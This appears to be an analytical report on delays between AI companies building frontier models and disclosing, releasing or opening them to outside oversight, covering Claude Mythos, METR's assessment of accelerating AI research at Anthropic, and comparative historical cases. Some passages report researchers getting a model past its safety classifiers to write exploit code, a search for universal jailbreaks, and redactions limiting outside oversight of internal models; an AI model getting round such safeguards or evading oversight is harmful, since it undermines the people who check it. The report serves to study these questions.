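| LaMDA, from its announcement in May 2021 | None | 15 months for testers, 22 for the public | Paper after 8 months | No known briefing |
| GPT-4, from the end of training in August 2022 | 7 months | 6 months through Bing, 7 under its own name | Not published | Outside testers before release |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Start unknown; preview in November 2024 | Preview in November 2024; full model in January 2025 | Published with the full model | No known briefing |

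The GPT-4 case shows that a company can tell evaluators about a model well before it tells the public. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, including researchers from the group that later became METR. No law required this, and OpenAI chose the testers and what they could test.

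## Claude Mythos: an AI model announced before it was sold

Anthropic has disclosed that its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Outsiders usually don't know when a company starts using a model internally. Anthropic announced the model in April but never put it on general sale. A newer model of the same class went on sale in June, was withdrawn three days later because of a government order, and came back in July.

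### From staff to partners to the public

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the announcement, an early version became available for internal use on 24 February. Because results during training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, Anthropic for the first time spent 24 hours checking whether a model might damage the company's computer systems before letting staff use it widely.

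Staff then found that the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without human help. One flaw it found was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, a system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Anthropic decided not to sell the model, and on 7 April announced it and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use.

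| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| Late March | Leaked material hints at the model | About 28 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | 42 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 goes on general sale | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws it after a government order | 108 |
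| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 127 |
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes on general sale | 135 |

The evidence for the leak is weak. It comes from a blog post, VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026), which dates the leak to two weeks before the announcement.

The 42 days to the announcement probably overstate how long Anthropic kept quiet about the abilities it described. The early version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic (2026) described Fable 5 as a new model, so the 105 days to general sale measure how long the public waited for this class of capability. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview itself to the public.

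By 7 April, many partners had been using the model for several weeks, so some outsiders had access before Anthropic acknowledged that it existed. Anthropic also gave it to outside testers, including government organisations, and discussed its hacking abilities with US officials. Anthropic hasn't published the dates of those contacts, but the delay before outside oversight began was at most about six weeks. The company still keeps the method private.

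### Three days on sale

On 9 June Anthropic launched its new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to the Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, and separate AI programs called classifiers check each of its conversations. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal *jailbreak*, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a short test.

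At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it, under US export controls, to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

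The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted more harmless programming work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and the controls ended on 30 June.

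US government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but the government still ordered the restriction three days after launch. Secrecy therefore did not cause this 19-day interruption, and briefing officials early did not guarantee Anthropic a predictable release.

### What OpenAI did

On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted security professionals. It was a version of a model already on sale, trained to refuse fewer security-related requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI set out a plan to verify thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and objected to companies trying to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves."

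In Ding's model, a public warning of danger can spur a rival, but the timing of GPT-5.4-Cyber is poor evidence that this happened here. OpenAI had started the access programme in February, and adapting an existing model takes much less work than training a new one. It released GPT-5.5, a stronger general model, in late April. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) then announced a limited preview of a cybersecurity version on 7 May.

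Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to sell its model. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who announces a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." At least at first, though, Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use rather than charging them.

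By late June OpenAI had a model that it called "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. It wanted to sell the model widely, but the government asked it to begin with a small group. The first customers needed government clearance, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the limited launch on 26 June and argued that this kind of government approval should not become the norm.

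The government request accounts for only the 13 days between the preview and the public launch on 9 July. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quoted the head of a software start-up who had been testing the model "for months". Some of that time presumably went into finishing the model, and OpenAI hasn't published the date its own staff first used it.

The government issued a legal order to Anthropic but only made a request to OpenAI, which agreed to it. An executive order of 2 June had asked agencies to design a voluntary system in which companies would show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release, but that system did not yet exist. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish" for investors, who might value AI companies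 less if officials could delay their best products.

### How large the advance was

Whether Anthropic had a good reason to wait depends partly on how dangerous the model was. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, two skills that Anthropic's announcement had combined. In the earlier example of the picture viewer that never checks the length of a title, finding the flaw means noticing the missing check, and exploiting it means working out which extra 500 bytes will make the computer run the attacker's commands.

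Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of exploitation into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, and Epoch AI took some scores from the developers, but AISI also judged Mythos Preview a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

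The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, who had already used other AI scanners, got five reports from Mythos Preview, one of which identified a real but minor flaw. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms, because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

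OpenAI reported a score comparable to Mythos Preview's on ExploitBench 80 days after the April announcement. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, so if progress had stayed on the old trend, competitors would not have matched it until about November. The comparison rests on one test, run by OpenAI, but it suggests that Anthropic could not have counted on a long lead.

### Safety, publicity or a shortage of chips

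Anthropic says it held the model back for safety. It stated in the system card that its safety policy did not require this, so the decision was voluntary. The strongest evidence for this explanation is that the necessary safeguards did not exist. Anthropic's best public model in early April, Claude Opus 4.6, had nothing that blocked hacking requests. The company said it would try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and in the month before Fable 5's launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number working on them. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive, told Fortune (2026) that greater confidence in those safeguards was very much the reason Anthropic released the model when it did.

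The mild consequences of the limited release do not show that the caution was unnecessary. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many security specialists thought the public reaction excessive. But only selected defenders had the model then, so we can infer little from those consequences about what criminals would have done with it.

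Altman's explanation, that this was marketing, accounts for the publicity better than for the delay in selling the model. Calling a model too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and Anthropic could have briefed software makers and governments more quietly. But it could also have announced the model and sold it the same day. If the danger had been only a sales pitch, independent tests should have found an ordinary model, but they found it unusually good at exploiting software flaws. Altman also had an obvious interest in making this argument.

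The third possibility is that Anthropic did not have enough chips to serve the public. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that this suspicion had grown by May, partly because Anthropic's services had become unreliable. Anthropic replied that its reason was purely safety. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that what a company really gives up by serving a model is the other work its chips could have done, which the holding condition includes in own-use value.

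Chips were scarce in June. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June, and said it would restore the model when capacity allowed. Developers, by contrast, pay by the *token*, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written once their free use ran out, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. A model's price doesn't necessarily reflect the cost of running it, but the gap is what one would expect if Anthropic had waited until it had a model it could afford to offer widely.

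But a chip shortage doesn't explain the form of the restriction. A company short of chips could have charged more or capped each customer's use, as Anthropic did in June. In April, it instead chose customers by what they would do with the model and limited them to cybersecurity work. It also offered up to $100 million of free use, enough for 800 billion output tokens at list price. So safety is the best-supported reason for the April restriction. Scarce chips may have lengthened the wait, but it's unclear by how much because the safeguards and the cheaper model arrived together.

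### Whether rivalry shortened the wait

In October, Dario Amodei cited the delay as proof that Anthropic would give up business for safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his statement that the company had held Mythos back for four months. Amodei was defending Anthropic against criticism, but the actual delay of 105 days, about three and a half months, is close to his figure.

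The lead Anthropic lost can be roughly measured in days. GPT-5.6 launched publicly on 9 July, 93 days after the announcement on 7 April. Fable 5 was on general sale for only 11 of those days, three before the government's order and eight after it. Anthropic's own decision kept it off general sale for 63 days, and the order did so for 19. This measure assumes that studying an earlier release would not have helped OpenAI finish GPT-5.6 sooner.

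Competition did not force Anthropic to sell its best model at once, even though OpenAI was close behind, but it may have shortened the wait. In April the company had no plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. On 28 May it said that a wider release was several weeks away, according to ZeroFox's *Pending Mythos Release Presents Unique Security Concerns* (2026), but it launched a public version 12 days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company went from considering existing safeguards inadequate to launching that version. At the launch, Anthropic said it had made the safeguards stricter than it would have liked so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly".

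This shows that Anthropic was in a hurry. But a company with no rivals would also want revenue from an expensive model, and Anthropic said that it wanted customers to benefit. Better evidence of competitive pressure would be a dated internal record, but no public one shows managers bringing the launch forward after hearing about GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6, much as Intel brought its gigahertz chip forward on rumours about AMD.

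Another sign would be if Anthropic had relaxed its April safety standard in June. But it had promised only that the safeguards would reliably prevent misuse, without saying what test they had to pass, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards met the standard or Anthropic lowered it. If companies published the date they first used each model internally, researchers could check whether companies wait less when a competitor has just caught up.

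Withholding a dangerous model also protects the public less as other developers reach the same level and attackers can get the capability elsewhere. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in late June that advances in models anyone can download had made the debate over Mythos irrelevant. Rivalry among developers can therefore end a delay even without competition for customers.

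### Releases that reached Europe late

Mythos was unusual because Anthropic initially withheld it from the public in every country. Delays in particular countries are much better documented. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7% in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

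The researchers found 68 cases and judged regulation to be the main cause of 56. Most of those 56 involved data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal information. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The researchers worked from public sources and called their judgements tentative. Companies also have some reason to blame a regulator when a product isn't ready.

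These cases show a limit to competitive pressure. All four companies competed for European customers, yet they sometimes gave up sales there to avoid legal risk. They seldom did so with their best models. They never delayed the model that ranked highest at the time in the UK, and they did so only once in the EU, where Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the company's chat website 71 days late. Even then, software developers in the EU could use the model from the first day.

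GovAI's method can't detect a delay like the one for Mythos, because it measures delays from the date a model becomes available in the United States. The report found no late public releases in Europe in the first five months of 2026, when Anthropic was holding back its strongest model. It also noted that several models had gone only to selected organisations, and suggested that American national security concerns might now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

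## Unreleased AI models in mathematics and AI research

Anthropic began selling a public version of Mythos about three and a half months after its staff started using an early version. AI companies use some models for months without selling them, and their incentive to disclose results depends on what the models do. When an unreleased model proves a theorem, its owner gains prestige by publishing first, so the result can reach the public within days even though the model does not. But if the model speeds up the company's own AI research, the company benefits from the head start and has reason to hide the size and source of that advantage.

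### Proofs without the model

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal standard. School students had sat the contest's two papers on 15 and 16 July. Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model on 21 July. Its head, Demis Hassabis, said the company had waited because the organisers wanted the students to receive their recognition first.

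Customers waited much longer for the models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, but it was a different model, and Delaney and Acharya reported that the olympiad model would stay unreleased for months. Google sold its subscribers a weaker version of its own olympiad model and gave the full version to a small group of mathematicians. Anyone who judged OpenAI's progress in mathematics by GPT-5 alone would have underestimated that progress, although the company had announced the better result three weeks earlier.

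A company can publish a proof without releasing the model that found it, because other people can check the proof without the model. Many AI-written proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they care about, but they don't have to trust the company or understand its model.

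On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They had a Lean version the next day. The company published both on 26 October, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The proof also settled two other central conjectures in the same area, so OpenAI could have lost a lot of credit if someone else had published first.

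Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the same theorem on 23 November, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each formula has about 2.4 quintillion terms. A well-known shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the theorem establishes that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

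Both releases came on the same day, so the second company probably already had most of its proof. It may have been about to publish, or it may have been withholding the result and rushed to release it after Anthropic published. The release dates don't show when either company found its proof. In Kocourek's model of a patent race, a firm hides its own success once a rival has revealed one. In mathematics, however, the second company does better to publish immediately, because a proof published the same day still earns credit as an independent discovery, while one published a month later may look like a copy.

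The Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to present a proof, which appeared in November 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model had also helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

In 1994 Partha Dasgupta and Paul David offered an explanation for this speed. They argued that scientists disclose quickly because their reward is recognition for being first, which they can claim only by publishing. People who profit from using a discovery do better to keep it secret. An AI company can be in both positions with the same model. In the terms of the holding condition, a proof has almost no own-use value, and a company that keeps one back risks losing the credit to a rival with similar models. Publishing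 has little downside, since a proof reveals almost nothing about how the company trained the model.

Publishing a proof reveals that the company has a model capable of producing it, and even a rumour of such a model can prompt a rival to act, as in the Navier–Stokes case that Ding cites. OpenAI could presumably start work within days of the rumours because it already had a capable model and only had to point it at the problem. A developer that delays publishing a proof could therefore be overtaken even by rivals that have not yet started on the problem.

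The pressure to publish is weaker when a result has a use besides earning credit. The encryption weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 were also mathematical discoveries, and the companies kept their methods secret. A theorem that made it cheaper to train models would also be worth more to its owner unpublished. The known results are the ones companies chose to announce, so it is unclear how many others they have kept secret.

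### A model for staff only

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a *risk report*, its periodic account of the dangers its models pose, which described an unreleased model called Model 2. The report covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" to write code, carry out longer tasks and generate data. Model 2 brought a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic had no plans to release it.

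Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell, and that Model 2 was one of them. This explanation is reasonable, since selling an intermediate model means building safeguards and setting aside chips to serve it, and a company may prefer to wait for the next one. Still, Anthropic's staff had a model that was better at their work than anything customers could buy.

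Delaney and Acharya's warning about a hidden frontier depends on how much unreleased models speed up the next round of research. Until November 2026, outsiders had little evidence of this except the companies' own statements.

### What METR examined at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate whether its models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

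Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and staff use of AI. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

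Anthropic's records included the date each model became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, calls this one of the most useful dates in the assessment because it puts a model that never went on sale on the same timeline as released ones.

METR worked from records and interviews, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

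### About twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with automated tests, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team, but not all, agreed.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on these tests in the past year as in the two years before it.

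| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on choices such as how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

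The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also found that including them made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a one-time jump. Without data on these unreleased models, the public had a less complete picture of the trend.

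METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace doubled, 80% of the gain came from AI, and the gains are additive, Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the gain came from AI.

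In informal polls, employees reported a far larger speedup, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Even if they were right, the company could speed up much less. Suppose an experiment takes one day to program and four days to run. Programming 12 times as fast would cut the first step to two hours, but the experiment would still take a little over four days, so a researcher running experiments one after another would finish only about 1.2 times as many. AI can also change what people attempt. Another researcher said that colleagues used to skip ideas that took a day or two to program and now tried many more of them.

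The estimate leaves a large question about work that is hard to grade, such as choosing which experiments to run. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs of this. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted these limits but considered the central finding significant, partly because METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

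### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed these topics in a table without giving their contents. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

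Anthropic said it had made the redactions to protect confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

This reasoning combines a commercial motive with a safety motive. Rivals would learn from the details, which is the kind of disclosure cost Verrecchia described. But Dario Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and a company that wants that has reason not to help its competitors speed up. Both motives are reasons to remove the same passages, so the redactions are weak evidence about which mattered more. They would be stronger evidence if METR could reveal whether Anthropic had also removed facts that were embarrassing but of no use to a rival.

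The conclusion may help competitors a little because they now have an outside estimate that AI has helped a leading company roughly double its pace, though they don't know which techniques were responsible. OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research, so they would probably have learned more from the missing details.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. That is a fair defence, because METR saw more than any outsider had before. The arrangement's weakness is that the company under review controlled both the access and the published evidence. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

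### How Anthropic's account changed

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. A company can cross it by having a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think it is close to having. A company can also cross it by making, or expecting to make, two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the pace without significant help from AI. This second route counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what Anthropic told the public about this threshold from August to November.

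In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions. By August, the company's most concrete tests of research tasks could also no longer detect improvements, because the models already did so well on them. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

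The public version of the August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but the private version also stated that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

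The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. Milgrom's salesman does the same when he reports only true facts and leaves out the ones that would change the buyer's mind. Anthropic had an argument for its wording, though, because it believed the true figure was probably lower than its estimate.

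METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote after reading the November assessment that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

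The next changes came from Anthropic's plan to sell shares. A company offering shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, known as an S-1, which describes its business and the risks to investors. Investors can sue over important false statements or omissions, so the company has a strong legal reason to correct the filing as its circumstances change. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October and amended it twice in the following 15 days.

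| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's or METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report, public version | Faster because of AI, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| 14 August | Risk report, private version | Just under 2, and plausibly more |
| 26 October | S-1 | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
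| 5 November | METR's assessment | About twice the earlier pace |
| 9 November | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though the judgement is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. In the filing, Anthropic stated that it had met the policy's threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its general pace of improvement rather than the performance of its current models. This is compatible with the judgement it had published about Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

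The change came five days after METR published its review, but the timing doesn't show whether METR, lawyers or new internal results persuaded Anthropic. The amendment of 2 November already included a warning that the company might soon meet the threshold, and METR had been discussing the data with Anthropic's staff for months.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. The public learned of the decision from a document written for investors. This gives some support to the view that the need for capital leads firms to disclose, as Darrough and Stoughton's model predicts, although here the law was largely responsible. A privately funded developer has no such filing to amend and can brief its investors in confidence.

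The filing also left out most of the information outsiders would need to judge the decision. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It had also removed forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Relying on forecasts is sensible, because by the time test scores reveal a faster trend, the research behind it is already finished. But it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

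The table below applies the four delays to these cases. The acceleration at Anthropic starts in October 2025, the date METR used to separate the earlier trend from the later one, although nobody could have measured the new trend when it began.

| Case | Existence | Use | Method | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model, from the contest in July 2025 | 3 days | Months | Not published | No known briefing |
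| OpenAI's local smoothing proof, from 18 October 2026 | 8 days | 8 days for the proof | Proof published; training of the models not published | No known briefing |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Start unknown; public on 14 August 2026 | No release planned | Not published | Start unknown |
| Faster research at Anthropic, from October 2025 | About 10 months to the August report, which understated it | Not a product | Mostly redacted | About 10 months until METR began its work inside the company |

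### Whether future models should stay inside

On 24 November Mills reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

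OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed that withholding a model is a solution, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work.

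Neither company's reply rules out keeping a model for internal use only. OpenAI's reply concerns the timing of releases, and a delay can become indefinite. Anthropic gives a good reason not to treat internal use as harmless, but a company could accept it and still decide that selling the model would be worse. The sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't show how many people at either company favour internal-only models or whether any executive does.

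Mills described one option in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Big Technology's July essay had recommended a similar approach for commercial reasons. A developer could therefore adopt this policy out of caution or for profit, and its customers would have trouble telling which. They would receive the model's output, as mathematicians now receive proofs, but could not test what else the model could do.

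## Which conditions predict a long delay

Outsiders can't see why Anthropic or OpenAI keeps a model in-house, but they can often see whether circumstances would allow it. The table rates thirteen cases on seven conditions, most of which come from the holding condition. The ratings are judgements, and another reader might rate some cases one step higher or lower. The last column gives the four delays, with a dash where a delay does not apply. The table omits cases with no known starting date, such as Huawei's 2023 processor and Anthropic's Model 2.

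| Case | Closest rival | Owner needed to sell it | Value for own use | What a buyer could learn | Threat to an older product | Chance of rediscovery | Legal duty to disclose | Delays: existence / use / method / oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's 1 GHz chip | Level | Yes | Low | Design, but not factory process | Low | Certain | None | None / over a year / unpublished / no known briefing |
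| IBM's copper wiring | 1–2 years behind | Yes | Low | Outline only | Low | High | None | 2 years / 3 years / outline after 2–3 years / no known briefing |
| Gilead's TAF | Barred by patent | No | None | The whole molecule | High | Irrelevant under patent | To the FDA | Up to 2 years / 14 years / in patents / none |
| Failed antidepressant trials | Level | No | Low | Little | High | Low | To the FDA | 22 of 36 unpublished by 2008 / – / – / none |
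| F-117 stealth aircraft | None known | No | High | Its shape | None | Medium | None; classified | 7 years / not for sale / partly secret / none for cleared officials |
| GCHQ's version of RSA | 3 years behind | No | Low | The whole method | None | High | None; classified | 3 years through others, 24 from GCHQ / same / same / none |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 16 years behind | No | High | Little | None | Low | None; IBM agreed to secrecy | 16 years through others, 20 from IBM / same / same / none |
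| Spectre and Meltdown | Level | No | None | The flaws, with expert testing | High | High | None | 7 months / – / 7 months / 7 months |
| Google's LaMDA | 18 months behind | No | Low | Answers only | High | High | None | None / 15–22 months / 8 months / no known briefing |
| GPT-4 | Behind | Yes | Low | Answers only | Low | High | None | 7 months / 6–7 months / unpublished / none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 months behind | Partly | High | Answers only | Low | High | None | 6 weeks / 15 weeks / unpublished / 6 weeks at most |
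| OpenAI's local smoothing proof | Probably level | No | None | The proof, but not the model | None | High | None | 8 days / 8 days / 8 days for the proof / no known briefing |
| Faster AI research at Anthropic | Close | No | Very high | Nothing | None | High | To investors, from October 2026 | 10 months / – / mostly redacted / 10 months |

### Where the long delays are

In these cases, the best predictor of a long delay is whether the owner needed income from selling the advance. Owners that needed it, even partly, kept a working product off the market for at most about seven months. That was the delay for GPT-4, and OpenAI spent most of it on further training. Intel and IBM took longer, but they had to turn a laboratory result into something a factory could make. Every owner that clearly chose to wait more than a year had other income. Gilead had TDF, Google had search advertising, and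 governments paid for the stealth aircraft and the cryptography.

Other income lets a firm delay disclosure but doesn't cause the delay. OpenAI earned nothing directly from its proof and published it in eight days because it wanted the credit.

Close rivals led firms to release products sooner only when the rivals could sell the same thing. Gilead had many competitors in HIV medicine, but none could sell TAF, so they did not speed its release. Intel and AMD were closely matched both in 2000, when they raced each other to market, and in 2017, when they kept the same chip flaws secret for seven months. Close rivals also did not make Anthropic tell the public sooner about the pace of its research.

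The chance of rediscovery affected when the public learned of a secret, but not when its owner disclosed it. GCHQ and IBM both stayed silent for years after academics published the same discoveries.

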